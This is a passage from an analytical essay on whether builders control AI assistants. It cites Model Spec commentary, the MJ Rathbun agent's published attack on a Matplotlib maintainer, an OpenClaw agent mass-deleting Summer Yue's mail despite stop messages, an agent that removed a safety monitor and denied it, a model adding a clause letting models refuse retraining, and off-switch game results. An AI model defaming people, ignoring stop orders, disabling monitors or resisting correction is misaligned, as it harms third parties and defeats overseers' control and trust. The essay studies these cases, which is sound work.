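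Some rules in OpenAI's Model Spec are much easier to override than others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the previous one and found the hierarchy of rules essentially unchanged. Root-level rules come only from OpenAI, and neither developers nor users can override them. A user can override a user-level principle by explicitly asking for something else. Guidelines are weaker still, and the context of a conversation can be enough to override them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that a builder can change, with firm limits only where OpenAI thinks people need protection.

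*Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why OpenAI gives builders this much freedom. The company doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If it trained them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone who used them.

Several of the new defaults would also help Ana if the model followed them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article on the rules about memory, explains that an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. The model also should not store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user describes it as one. Ana's assistant made roughly this mistake when it turned a remark about her evenings into a ban on evening invitations. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays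 bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. Ana would be glad of that safeguard, which she might never have thought to request.

The model still has to judge when such a default applies. OpenAI wants it to mention that a user might regret an angry email, but not to treat its guess about what the user would eventually want as the user's decision. The model has to start objecting at some point between a mildly irritable email and a ruinous one. Ana didn't choose that point, and it isn't clear that OpenAI did. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases.

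OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before publishing it, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Anthropic similarly says that the text of *Claude’s Constitution* "directly shapes" the behaviour of its Claude models through training, but warns that their behaviour may not always match it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, states more bluntly that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". This training is meant to give a model good values and conduct, but Lindsey reports that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

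This matters a lot for assistants, because they put a model in unusual contexts. Ana's assistant runs on a timer with nobody in the conversation, and it reads its own old notes and other people's mail. A model that is tactful with a person in a chat window may be less tactful in that setting, and its developer can't promise otherwise.

*Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) describes a case in which a builder got something he had neither requested nor wanted. Lundqvist was using a Claude model to write training documents meant to make another model readier to accept correction, and he asked for this to seem natural "even in extreme cases". Claude added a clause allowing a model to refuse to carry out a change it found abhorrent. On later tests, consent to objectionable retraining stayed at zero however much of the material he used, although the same technique had worked for other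 unintuitive beliefs. When he pressed Claude to explain, it said that he hadn't requested the clause and that its notes contained no reason for it. Lundqvist calls this highly anecdotal, and careless drafting would explain the clause about as well as reluctance to do the task.

Step 1 is therefore true only of part of the assistant, but that alone doesn't refute the argument. Drivers control their cars well enough without designing the brakes, because brakes behave much the same from day to day and the manufacturer knows how they behave. Ana could likewise control an assistant whose model she didn't train if she or somebody else could predict how it would act in the situations she puts it in. At present the developers can only partly predict this.

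### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an assistant did something in public that its builder claims not to have intended. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular Python charting library, and he reviews pull requests, which are code changes that outsiders propose. According to Willison (2026), a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request in response to a "Good first issue" about a minor speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request.

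Shambaugh's first reason, given in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, is that Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to spare its volunteers extra work. His second is that he had written up this issue so that a beginner could learn from it, and had spent longer describing and testing the improvement than he would have needed to make it. The maintainers later decided that the change was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

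The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an AI agent running on OpenClaw. The agent researched Shambaugh's history, wrote a post of about 1,100 words attacking him, published it on its own blog, and linked to it in its reply to the rejection. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the incident to 11 February and reports that the post accused him of bias and "gatekeeping" and included claims that he disputes. Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally from people who had followed a link to its post and hadn't read his.

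Within days the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's post, available as AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), reproduces the agent's instruction file and much of the operator's statement. The operator had wanted to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software, and thought of it as "a kind of social experiment". They ran the agent on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from their personal data, and gave it its own accounts. They switched between models from several companies so no single company could see everything the agent did. They had it create its own scheduled jobs for finding projects, submitting code and answering comments. They also told it to blog often about its work, so they could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

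Most of the operator's messages were very short, such as "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". When the agent told them about a comment on a pull request, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They describe their whole involvement as replies of five to ten words with minimal supervision. They deny ordering the attack or reading it before publication. (They wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding sentences make sense only if they left out a "not".) By their account, their only response when the agent reported that people were reacting badly was to tell it, "you should act more professional".

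The instruction file, SOUL.md, is about a page of plain English. It describes the agent as "a scientific programming God". The agent's instructions are to have strong opinions, be brief, use humour, support free speech, and not "stand down" or let humans or AI bully it. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" reads: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

The agent ran for six more days after the attack appeared. The operator did not explain why, and apologised only conditionally: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize" (quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*). Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

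Nobody outside has the agent's full logs, so Shambaugh estimates the probability of three explanations. He thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval. He points out that the pull request, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and that the long posts came too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. Their style also differs from the operator's, even in the type of apostrophe. He gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, because the operator is anonymous, could have invented the file, could have messaged the agent at any time during those 59 hours, and may have liked the attention. He assigns the remaining 5% to the possibility that a human wrote the post or produced it in an ordinary chat session, without an agent.

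These estimates come from one man, who was also the target of the attack, but he lists evidence both for and against his preferred explanation. Only that explanation counts against the builder's argument. If the operator ordered the attack, the assistant did what its builder wanted, and step 2 is unaffected.

### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

Suppose the operator's account is true and they didn't foresee the attack. They could perhaps have predicted that the agent would sooner or later publish something hostile about somebody, though nobody could have predicted a thousand words about prejudice, aimed at Scott Shambaugh, in that particular week. The agent's job was to send code to strangers, some of whom were bound to reject it. It had a blog, a file with instructions to push back, and an operator who had told it to respond without asking. Shambaugh thinks that if the operator wrote the file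 more or less as published, the attack was a predictable consequence of negligence or apathy, though perhaps an unintended one.

The view that the operator could have foreseen the attack from the file relies partly on hindsight. Shambaugh is also struck by how ordinary the file is, because people who want a model to behave badly usually need elaborate tricks to get past its training, and this file has none. OpenClaw had been available for about two weeks, and he knew of no earlier attack of this kind. In his first reconstruction, written before he had seen the file, he derived much the same attack from OpenClaw's harmless defaults, among them "be genuinely helpful" and "be resourceful before asking". If the attack can be derived from either a combative file or a helpful one, reading the file wouldn't have helped the operator much in predicting it.

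The agent's ability to publish anything about anyone, without a person reading it first, was a better reason to worry than its personality. Even without predicting how the model would react to rejection, a careful operator could have seen that nothing would stop a vicious post from going out, and concluded that someone should read each post first.

A builder could therefore have foreseen this kind of harm from the assistant's powers, but the wording of the file was a much poorer guide to how it would happen. A builder today can also learn from the case of MJ Rathbun.

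### If the assistant rewrote its own file

The operator may not have written the lines in SOUL.md that mattered. OpenClaw's default version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to update it as the agent learns who it is, and MJ Rathbun's copy kept that invitation. The operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" entered the file or took their final form. Early on, the agent also spent time on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post to one another, and may have absorbed ideas there. Some lines have a human's spelling mistakes, and others look like a model's prose. Shambaugh suspects that the operator supplied several lines and the agent edited and added to them.

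If so, step 1 is false of the lines that the agent wrote, but it is less clear how much control the operator lost. Suppose two operators have identical files on the morning of the attack. One wrote every line, and the other's agent wrote half of them over the previous week. If both read the file that morning, they can predict the day's behaviour equally well, and either can delete a line. Only the operator who wrote the whole file knows what it contains without reading it. An assistant that edits its own instructions reduces its builder's control mostly by making the builder's knowledge of them out of date.

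The loss grows over time. Each edit influences the behaviour that leads to the next edit, and whatever the agent happens to read can also affect what it changes. Shambaugh compares the process to a random walk that starts from the operator's first version. An operator might guess fairly well what the agent will do under today's file but have no idea what the file will contain after fifty edits.

MJ Rathbun's file included an instruction to tell the user about any change, but the agent could rewrite the file, including that instruction. Making the file read-only would have been an enforced limit, and step 1 would have stayed true of the whole file. The operator controlled whether the file could change, and gave up much of their control over what it would become by leaving it editable.

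### Where code stops and the model chooses

One notorious agent can't show how assistants generally work. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) examined the code, prompts and documentation of twelve open-source projects to find out what each system may remember, when it may act or make contact, and whether anything enforces the limits. Four were assistants, four were AI companions, which people set up as friends or partners, one was both, and three were reusable components. The researchers read the code without running it, so their findings concern what the systems allow. They chose the projects for comparison, not as a representative sample.

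Companions and assistants turned out to share most of their machinery. In both, code creates an occasion to act, such as a timer or a long silence, and the model decides what to do with it. One companion, pulse, wakes its model and offers it a choice of exploring, creating something, contacting the user or resting. The systems differ in what has the final say over a message that the user didn't request:

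| System | Rule about unrequested messages | What has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient (assistant) | Hold notifications during quiet hours | Code |
| Miru (companion) | Check first whether the user was recently active | Code |
| N.E.K.O (companion) | Pause contact after the user says goodbye | Code |
| GAIA (assistant) | End a mistaken background run without notifying the user | The model, which has an instruction to do so |
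| dylan-heartbeat (companion) | Send the output unless it contains a marker for "no action" | The model, with sending as the default |

The same unwanted message therefore has a different explanation in each system. In Sentient, the developer's checks missed a situation; in GAIA, the model didn't follow an instruction; and in dylan-heartbeat, everything may have worked as designed. As Feng and colleagues observe, a user can't tell from the conversation which of these happened. Step 2 works well where code makes the final decision, because anyone who reads the code can work out what it will block. If the model decides instead, the builder needs to know how the model behaves to predict what it will block.

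Some limits combine enforcement by the program with a model's judgment. When a user turns down a suggestion from Leon, another assistant, the program suggests similar things less often from then on. But a model first judges whether the user's reply was a refusal, and it could interpret "maybe later" either way. The program's enforcement is therefore only as dependable as the model's judgment.

For the second half of their research, Feng and colleagues interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. One had connected her companion to tools and a timer. She once mentioned in passing that she regretted not going to a certain school, and after a scheduled wake-up the companion searched the school's website, which moved her. When asked whether it mattered that a program had triggered the search, she said it didn't, because the program only woke her companion up and "what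 he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment".

She rejected something close to step 2 even though she had built the system and knew how it worked. The researchers treat remarks like hers as evidence of how people experience their companions, and they don't claim that the companions are conscious. She has a point whether or not a model can want anything. The timer explains why the companion acted at, say, half past three, but not why it looked up a school. She hadn't chosen that search, which also depended on her old remark, the model's training, and perhaps some chance in how the model picks its words.

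Ten interviews can't establish how common this view is. All ten participants were women aged 19 to 37, nine described their companions as romantic partners, and the researchers found them through posts on one social media platform. People who post about a relationship with an AI are presumably more inclined than most to believe it makes choices. Someone whose assistant sorts invoices might describe the same timer and model differently. The researchers also didn't verify participants' reports about their own settings.

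### Changing it at will

MJ Rathbun's operator could have rewritten the file or withdrawn the agent's accounts on any of those six days. They had the power that step 3 describes but made almost no use of it. A defender of the builder's argument can fairly reply that unused power still counts, as a parent who lets a child stay up late still controls bedtime. But changing the settings affects only what the assistant does next, and people were already reading the post by the time the operator had any reason to change them.

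One of the builders whom Feng and colleagues interviewed made better use of the same power. Her companion had modified files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. When she found out, she changed its permissions to read-only so that it could no longer edit anything. This is step 3 working as it should, because she enforced a limit instead of hoping the companion would behave, but she did so after the damage was done. Feng and colleagues found that enforced limits tended to appear after something had gone wrong.

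A builder also has to know what to change. Another participant's companion kept selecting the wrong tools. She suspected first her prompt's length, then the model, then an overfull context. She tried shorter prompts and fewer tools but never found the cause, and she lost patience and used the companion less. A third participant noticed that her companion no longer sounded like itself and suspected that the developer had altered the model, a change she could not have reversed with her own settings. Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful for finding the cause of such problems. Lindsey reports a growing concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words.

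Step 3 also assumes that the wish to change the settings is the builder's own. One woman's companion had complained that her system prompt was "a bit too controlling", as if she were writing it an instruction manual, and at its "strong suggestion" she deleted much of the prompt. She had also been reading about how other people set up theirs, so the companion was not the only influence on her decision. She kept the right to intervene when it made mistakes, and she used her power over the prompt exactly as step 3 describes, but she used it to remove her own instructions, partly because the companion had asked her to.

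### Employers and dog owners

A builder could reply that control doesn't require this much elsewhere. An employer doesn't choose an employee's character, couldn't predict most of what he will do on a given morning, and would be a poor manager if she tried to dictate it. She still controls what her firm does, because she hires with some care, explains the job, decides who may sign contracts, and hears about problems. Similarly, dog owners don't create their dogs' temperaments from scratch or know what their dogs will chase, but an owner who has trained her dog and keeps it on a lead near the road has it under control. On this view, step 2 demands too much. A builder needs to have a fair idea of the assistant's habits and set firm limits on what it can do, but she doesn't need to predict each action. The tracking and tracing conditions support this view, since neither requires a person to direct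 or foresee each act.

The comparison is strong, and in some ways it understates what a builder can do. Ana can test her assistant on a hundred invented emails before she connects her real account, which no employer could decently do with a new secretary. She can read everything it has sent, and she can delete a rule from its file without offending it. Unlike a dog, the assistant can also follow written instructions.

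But an employer's control depends on facts about employees that may not hold for an agent. An employee knows without being told not to publish an attack on a customer who turns down a sample, and he has a reputation and a salary to lose. He also stays the same person from week to week, so his employer gets to know him. MJ Rathbun's operator kept changing the model behind the agent, which is a little like sending a different stranger to work each day with the same notes. If an employee does something strange, his employer can ask him why and has some chance of an honest answer from memory. Lundqvist also asked why, but learned that there was no record of a reason.

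Employers can also lose control of the people they hire. Suppose a manager hired a spokesman, told him to stand up to bullies, gave him the password to the company's website, and answered his questions with "you respond, dont ask me". Few people would say she controlled what he published. The comparison with employers therefore supports the claim that builders have control only when they do what competent employers do, which MJ Rathbun's operator mostly didn't.

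A dog is a better model for an assistant's limits than for its habits. People have kept dogs for thousands of years and know the worst a dog can do, which is to bite someone or run into traffic. A lead and a muzzle prevent most of that. The worst an assistant can do, however, depends on its accounts, and one with a bank login and a blog can do kinds of harm that its builder may never have listed. An assistant with permission to change its own settings can also effectively remove its own limits, whereas a dog doesn't let itself off the lead.

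Narrow permissions are therefore the strongest part of the builder's case. If Ana could accept every action that her assistant's permissions allow, she wouldn't have to predict which one it will choose. An assistant that can spend at most £20 a week can't lose her £2,000, even if a clever advertisement misleads it. Even the MJ Rathbun case offers some support. The operator kept the assistant on a separate machine with separate accounts to protect their own personal data, and there is no sign that any of it leaked, though nobody had set a limit to protect Shambaugh.

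Limits on what an assistant writes are harder to set, because code can check an amount or an address but can't so easily check whether a paragraph is fair. Without its blog, the assistant MJ Rathbun could still have put the same accusations in its reply to the pull request, and it couldn't contribute to open-source projects without replying to people. Any assistant that writes to others on someone's behalf has this gap in its limits. The builder can fill it by reading what the assistant writes before it goes out, or can rely on the model's judgment, which she didn't choose and can't fully predict.

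## Whether approving and stopping actions amounts to control

Ana may admit that she can't predict what the assistant she built will do and that she didn't choose the model's habits. She may still say she is in control, because the assistant asks before it acts and she can stop it whenever she likes. People control many other things this way. A newspaper editor doesn't know what her reporters will write, but she controls what the paper prints if she reviews every article and can reject any of them.

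Being able to approve or stop articles gives the editor control because she reads them and printing doesn't start until she decides. An assistant may act before its builder decides, and it may produce far more than its builder can read.

### A machine that finishes first

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that people can interfere at any time with a machine they have made. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He thought people could probably understand any machine they made sooner or later, but perhaps long after it had finished its task, when criticism no longer helps. He gave the example of a driver whose car might hit a wall before he could react to what he saw and stop. His examples also included checkers programs, which could beat their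 own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

Wiener also worried that someone able to stop a machine might not know when to do so. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he can't stand up because he gets no signals from his limbs about their position. Someone who has a working off switch but doesn't know what the machine is doing has much the same problem. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory runs slowly enough for him to halt it on any working day, but he doesn't know that he needs to.

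Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it starts, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. This advice is little help to a builder, who wants a stop button because she can't be sure of her instructions.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, had an OpenClaw agent running on a Mac mini. After it had worked well for weeks on what she called her toy inbox, she gave it her real one. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about what followed. She told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete in that inbox too, and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

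The real inbox was much bigger, and its size triggered compaction of the older messages. Yue said the agent lost her original instruction in the process. It then began deleting mail in bulk. A note beside one of its commands began "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", followed by an exception for messages already on a list to keep.

Yue was following this on her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and its commands included another note about looping until it had cleared everything old. She wrote that she had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb".

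The public evidence consists of her posts and screenshots, so the AI Incident Database (2026) describes the incident as something she reported. Her explanation is plausible, because compaction can drop an instruction that exists only in the chat. But Gizmodo reports that her screenshots end with the agent writing that it remembered the instruction and had "violated" it. She could still be right, because the instruction could have come back into the agent's context by then, and a model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence. If the agent had the instruction throughout, the case is more worrying for other builders, because saving the rule in a permanent file wouldn't have helped.

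On either explanation, Yue had only instructed the assistant to wait for her approval, and nothing in the software stopped it from deleting emails before she agreed. Her weeks with the toy inbox couldn't reveal this, because an assistant that waits when asked looks the same as one that the software forces to wait. She called it a "rookie mistake" and said the earlier success had made her overconfident.

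### Having a stop command and being able to use it

Yue did have a stop command. According to PC Gamer, someone pointed out to her that the word "stop" would have aborted whatever the agent was doing. She had tried several variations but never the word by itself. (The magazine found this odd enough to wonder whether the episode was real, then conceded that people in a panic do odd things.)

OpenClaw's software aborts a run when it receives certain exact messages. Other messages can steer the run, but according to OpenClaw's documentation, steering does not abort tools that are already working, and users must choose a separate setting if they want every new message to interrupt. So Yue was sending instructions to the model when she needed to send one of the exact messages that the software recognizes as a command to abort.

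The developers responded quickly. A test version numbered 24 February added new stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and allowed for exclamation marks, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). OpenClaw's published list now includes all three of Yue's commands, but not "stop deleting my email", which many people would write.

Even when the software recognises a stop command, it may not stop cleanly. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and pointed out that designers have to decide what happens to actions already in progress. The system might abort at once, finish the current step, or try to undo what it has just done. If Ana's assistant is moving her to a later flight and has already cancelled the first booking when she tells it to stop, an immediate halt leaves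 her without a seat.

She also has to know when to stop it. Yue could tell, because mass deletion is conspicuous and she was watching as it happened. Her difficulty was like that of Wiener's driver. Ana is more often like the owner of the bottle factory. When her assistant declined dinner with her brother, it sent one polite email that looked like many others, so she would not have pressed a stop button, however good it was. Some products require the user to watch while the agent works on a sensitive site such as a bank's. Feng, Kim and their co-authors doubt that this keeps users very attentive, and compare it to requiring drivers of partly automated cars to keep their hands on the wheel.

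### What a check is worth

An approval step avoids some of these problems because the assistant waits, so the person doesn't have to notice anything in time. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when such waiting is worthwhile. In the game, a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it isn't certain what that is. It is considering an action whose value to her, U, may be positive or negative. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

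A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting for her is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the expected value, an average weighted by probability. Without her, the robot has to choose once for all cases, and the best it can get is max(E[U], 0). The first quantity can never be smaller than the second:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

It is strictly larger whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, since the human then stops the bad actions and allows the good ones.

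"The Off-Switch Game" examines when a robot would have reason to leave its off switch alone. A robot that is certain of its objective learns nothing from the human's decision, so if she might make a mistake, it does better to disable the switch. A robot that aims to benefit her but is uncertain what would do so has reason to leave the switch alone, because if she switches it off, the action it was planning was probably bad for her.

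The same arithmetic gives the value of a check to the person who makes it. Suppose Ana's assistant could move a meeting so that she catches an earlier train. The move has a 0.6 probability of suiting her, worth +10, and a 0.4 probability of upsetting something the assistant doesn't know about, worth −8. If the assistant acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If Ana checks first and is always right, she allows the move only when it suits her, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.0, which is 3.2 higher than without the check.

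Now suppose she errs at a rate e, rejecting good proposals and approving bad ones equally often. The value of asking her is

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e

| How the decision is made | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Ana checks and never errs | 6.0 |
| Ana checks and errs 20% of the time | 4.2 |
| The assistant acts without asking | 2.8 |
| Ana approves everything | 2.8 |
| Ana tosses a coin | 1.4 |

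Once e exceeds about 0.35, her check is worse than no check. If she approves everything, the result is the same as if the assistant had never asked, except that she has spent time clicking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out more generally that when the human's response is unrelated to U, waiting for it can't be better than choosing the better of acting and switching off.

Their own example of a bad checker is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in an automated car. It would be irresponsible to show him a big red off switch. They model human error less crudely than the table does, assuming that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They also assume that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions as usually unrealistic and shows that for any pattern of belief and error, the robot's best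 choice depends on five statistics.

An assistant that wanted only Ana's good, and estimated that she errs 40% of the time, would have reason to stop asking her. She would be better off on average but would have lost control of the decision. In the game, only outcomes have value. If being asked were also worth 1 to her in itself, her check would be worth keeping until her error rate reached about 46%, so she would have reason to keep it at 40%. A person can therefore have reasons to keep a veto that she uses badly, even though it gives her very little control over how things turn out.

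The model also assumes that checking takes the human no effort. The paper warns designers that a robot too uncertain about what people want will be ineffective, but its model leaves out fatigue. Whether real people tire of checking is an empirical question.

### How people approve

Much of the best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which until August 2026 asked users by default to approve its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone proves little, because most of the requests were probably for harmless commands that a careful reader would also have approved.

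Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval request with a request for a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already handled 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a model to judge each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

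In the train example, a checker who never rejected a good proposal and caught 13.6% of the bad ones would raise the expected value from 2.8 to about 3.2, out of a possible 6.0. If she caught 5% of them, she would add less than 0.2.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most builders do, because they were working in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk. Someone might well look harder at a command that could delete her own photographs. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify, because it published these results while making the automated check the default. It also offers some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to work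 in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The artificial environment does not easily explain the decline within the experiment, since it was the same for earlier and later requests.

Users also turn off approval requests. By June 2026, 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

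People also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, which suggests that they may not simply have become complacent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

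The reasons people gave for interrupting only partly fit that reading. The most common, behind 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user already had enough help to continue alone. People who interrupt for these reasons are paying attention, but their interruptions don't show how many harmful actions they missed. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And programmers can run the code to see whether it works, as Anthropic acknowledges, but Ana can't test whether her reply will offend Tomas before she sends it.

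### More than anyone can read

A person who supervises an assistant by watching it has to read what it produces. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (October 2026) that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents wrote. According to *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours a week, finance and accounting staff 43, and engineers and researchers 424, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute and include no time to think about the text.

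People don't have to read everything an agent writes. Much of it is intermediate work, and a good manager doesn't read every draft her staff throw away. Anthropic's employees also run far more agents than an ordinary builder does. But even one assistant can produce a fair amount. Ana got hers partly to spend less time on email, yet if it writes 300 words at each of its 48 daily wake-ups, she would need almost an hour a day to read them.

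So Ana has to read selectively, and the assistant may not help her much in choosing what to read. One engineer at Anthropic complained that agents ask for a juice box to be opened with the same alarm they would use to report a bleeding finger. Hochstein attributes this to agents lacking a good model of what the person is doing and when an interruption is worthwhile. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, adds that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. This puts pressure on Ana to answer quickly, because the work stops while she thinks about a request, and approving the request is the fastest way to restart it.

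### Feeling in control

In an experiment with 450 people in the US, participants didn't feel more in control when an AI agent always asked for their approval. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, had an agent speak for each participant in a simulated group chat, either a work meeting or a discussion of a family trip. Participants had first supplied real personal information, including things they didn't want the others in the chat to know. The agent asked a third of them for approval before every message, asked another third only when a second model detected something sensitive in the message, and never asked the rest.

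People whose agent asked them only about risky messages reported more control than people whose agent asked about every message. The first group formally had less control, because the second could edit or block any message. The authors suggest that constant requests wear people down and shift the burden onto them, while a well-timed request gives them something to decide.

They also compared how well people noticed leaks. Among people whose agent could use all their information, 68% recognised that it had disclosed something sensitive if it asked only about risky messages, compared with 62% if it always asked and 58% if it never asked. Each group had about 50 people, so the gap between the first two is only three people and could easily be chance. The result for how much control people felt they had is more reliable, though it comes from a single short session in a simulated chat.

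Felt control is therefore poor evidence of actual control. If the second model broke and started picking ten messages a week at random, each with the same warning, Ana would still get a manageable number of requests. She might still feel consulted about the things that matter, while her assistant could disclose anything in the other messages without asking her. Her feeling of control depends on how the assistant asks, and it matches her real control only if something else ensures that the assistant asks about the right things. In the experiment, the detector raised almost no false alarms but missed about one in six of the messages that contained something sensitive.

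Participants who felt more in control also worried less about their privacy, trusted the agent more and were more willing to use it. That is healthy when the control is real, but a false sense of control leads people to hand over more than they otherwise would, as Yue did after an approval step had seemed to work for some weeks.

### Fewer approvals, better chosen

These findings make a fairly strong case against asking people to approve every action. People pay less attention as requests accumulate, so each unnecessary request makes the next one less likely to get a proper look. They do still scrutinise some requests. Claude Code users approved 97% of individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans it presented, perhaps because a plan contains more to disagree with and comes before the work has started. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from its customers' agents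 were irreversible. It argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety, and that the aim should be to put people in a position to intervene when it matters.

The arithmetic of the off-switch game supports the same conclusion. Suppose that of every hundred actions Ana's assistant proposes, 99 are worth +10 to her and one is worth −8. Acting without asking yields 9.82 per action on average, and a perfect check would raise that only to 9.90. If Ana errs even 1% of the time, her checking does more harm than good. But if the bad action is worth −800, as deleting her inbox might be, acting without asking yields only 1.9, and her check is worth having even if she errs 40% of the time. So it makes sense for the assistant to ask before taking the kinds of action that could turn out very badly, even when a given one probably won't.

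But somebody or something has to pick which actions Ana reviews. If a model picks, she controls only what it brings to her, and she is again relying on judgment she didn't choose. Willison accepts that people can't safely click "OK" every few steps, but notes that the automated check lets through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

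Harm can also build up from actions that are each too small to need approval. Ana's assistant doesn't need to ask her before accepting one lunch invitation, but after it has accepted fifteen, she has no free lunch hour until March. She would be more likely to notice this from a weekly summary than from separate requests for approval.

She can depend less on a model's judgment by deciding for herself which kinds of action need her approval, using categories that program code can recognise. The software could hold every payment above £50, every first message to a new person and every deletion of more than ten emails until she agrees, regardless of the model's assessment. Like other enforced limits, these rules are blunt, so they will stop some harmless payments and miss a cruel message to an old friend.

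Ana can also give herself more time to catch mistakes. If deleted mail stays in a bin for thirty days, she doesn't have to catch the deletion as it happens, and Yue would not have had to run. Delaying outgoing messages by an hour would help in a similar way, though replies would be slower. Ana still has to check the bin or read the waiting messages in time, and she has to know enough about her own affairs to spot mistakes. That may get harder the longer the assistant has been handling them.

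## Whether builders answer for actions they did not control

Ana's checks will miss some of her assistant's mistakes, and some of those will hurt other people. Suppose the households on her street share a drain, and her assistant answers questions in their group chat about repairing it. When a neighbour asks about Owen, the plumber, the assistant confuses two invoices and wrongly replies that he charged twice for one job. Owen loses £600 of work as a result.

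Ana had tested her assistant on a hundred invented messages, told it to stick to dates and prices, and read its posts every Friday. Ben's assistant made the same mistake about Owen in a similar chat a few streets away, costing Owen another £600. Ben had copied an instruction file that told the assistant to take no nonsense from tradesmen, and he never read anything it wrote. Neither builder wanted the accusation or knew of it until Owen complained.

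### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the things that learning machines do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or prevent some of its actions.
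3. So neither of them had enough control over those actions.
4. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
5. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

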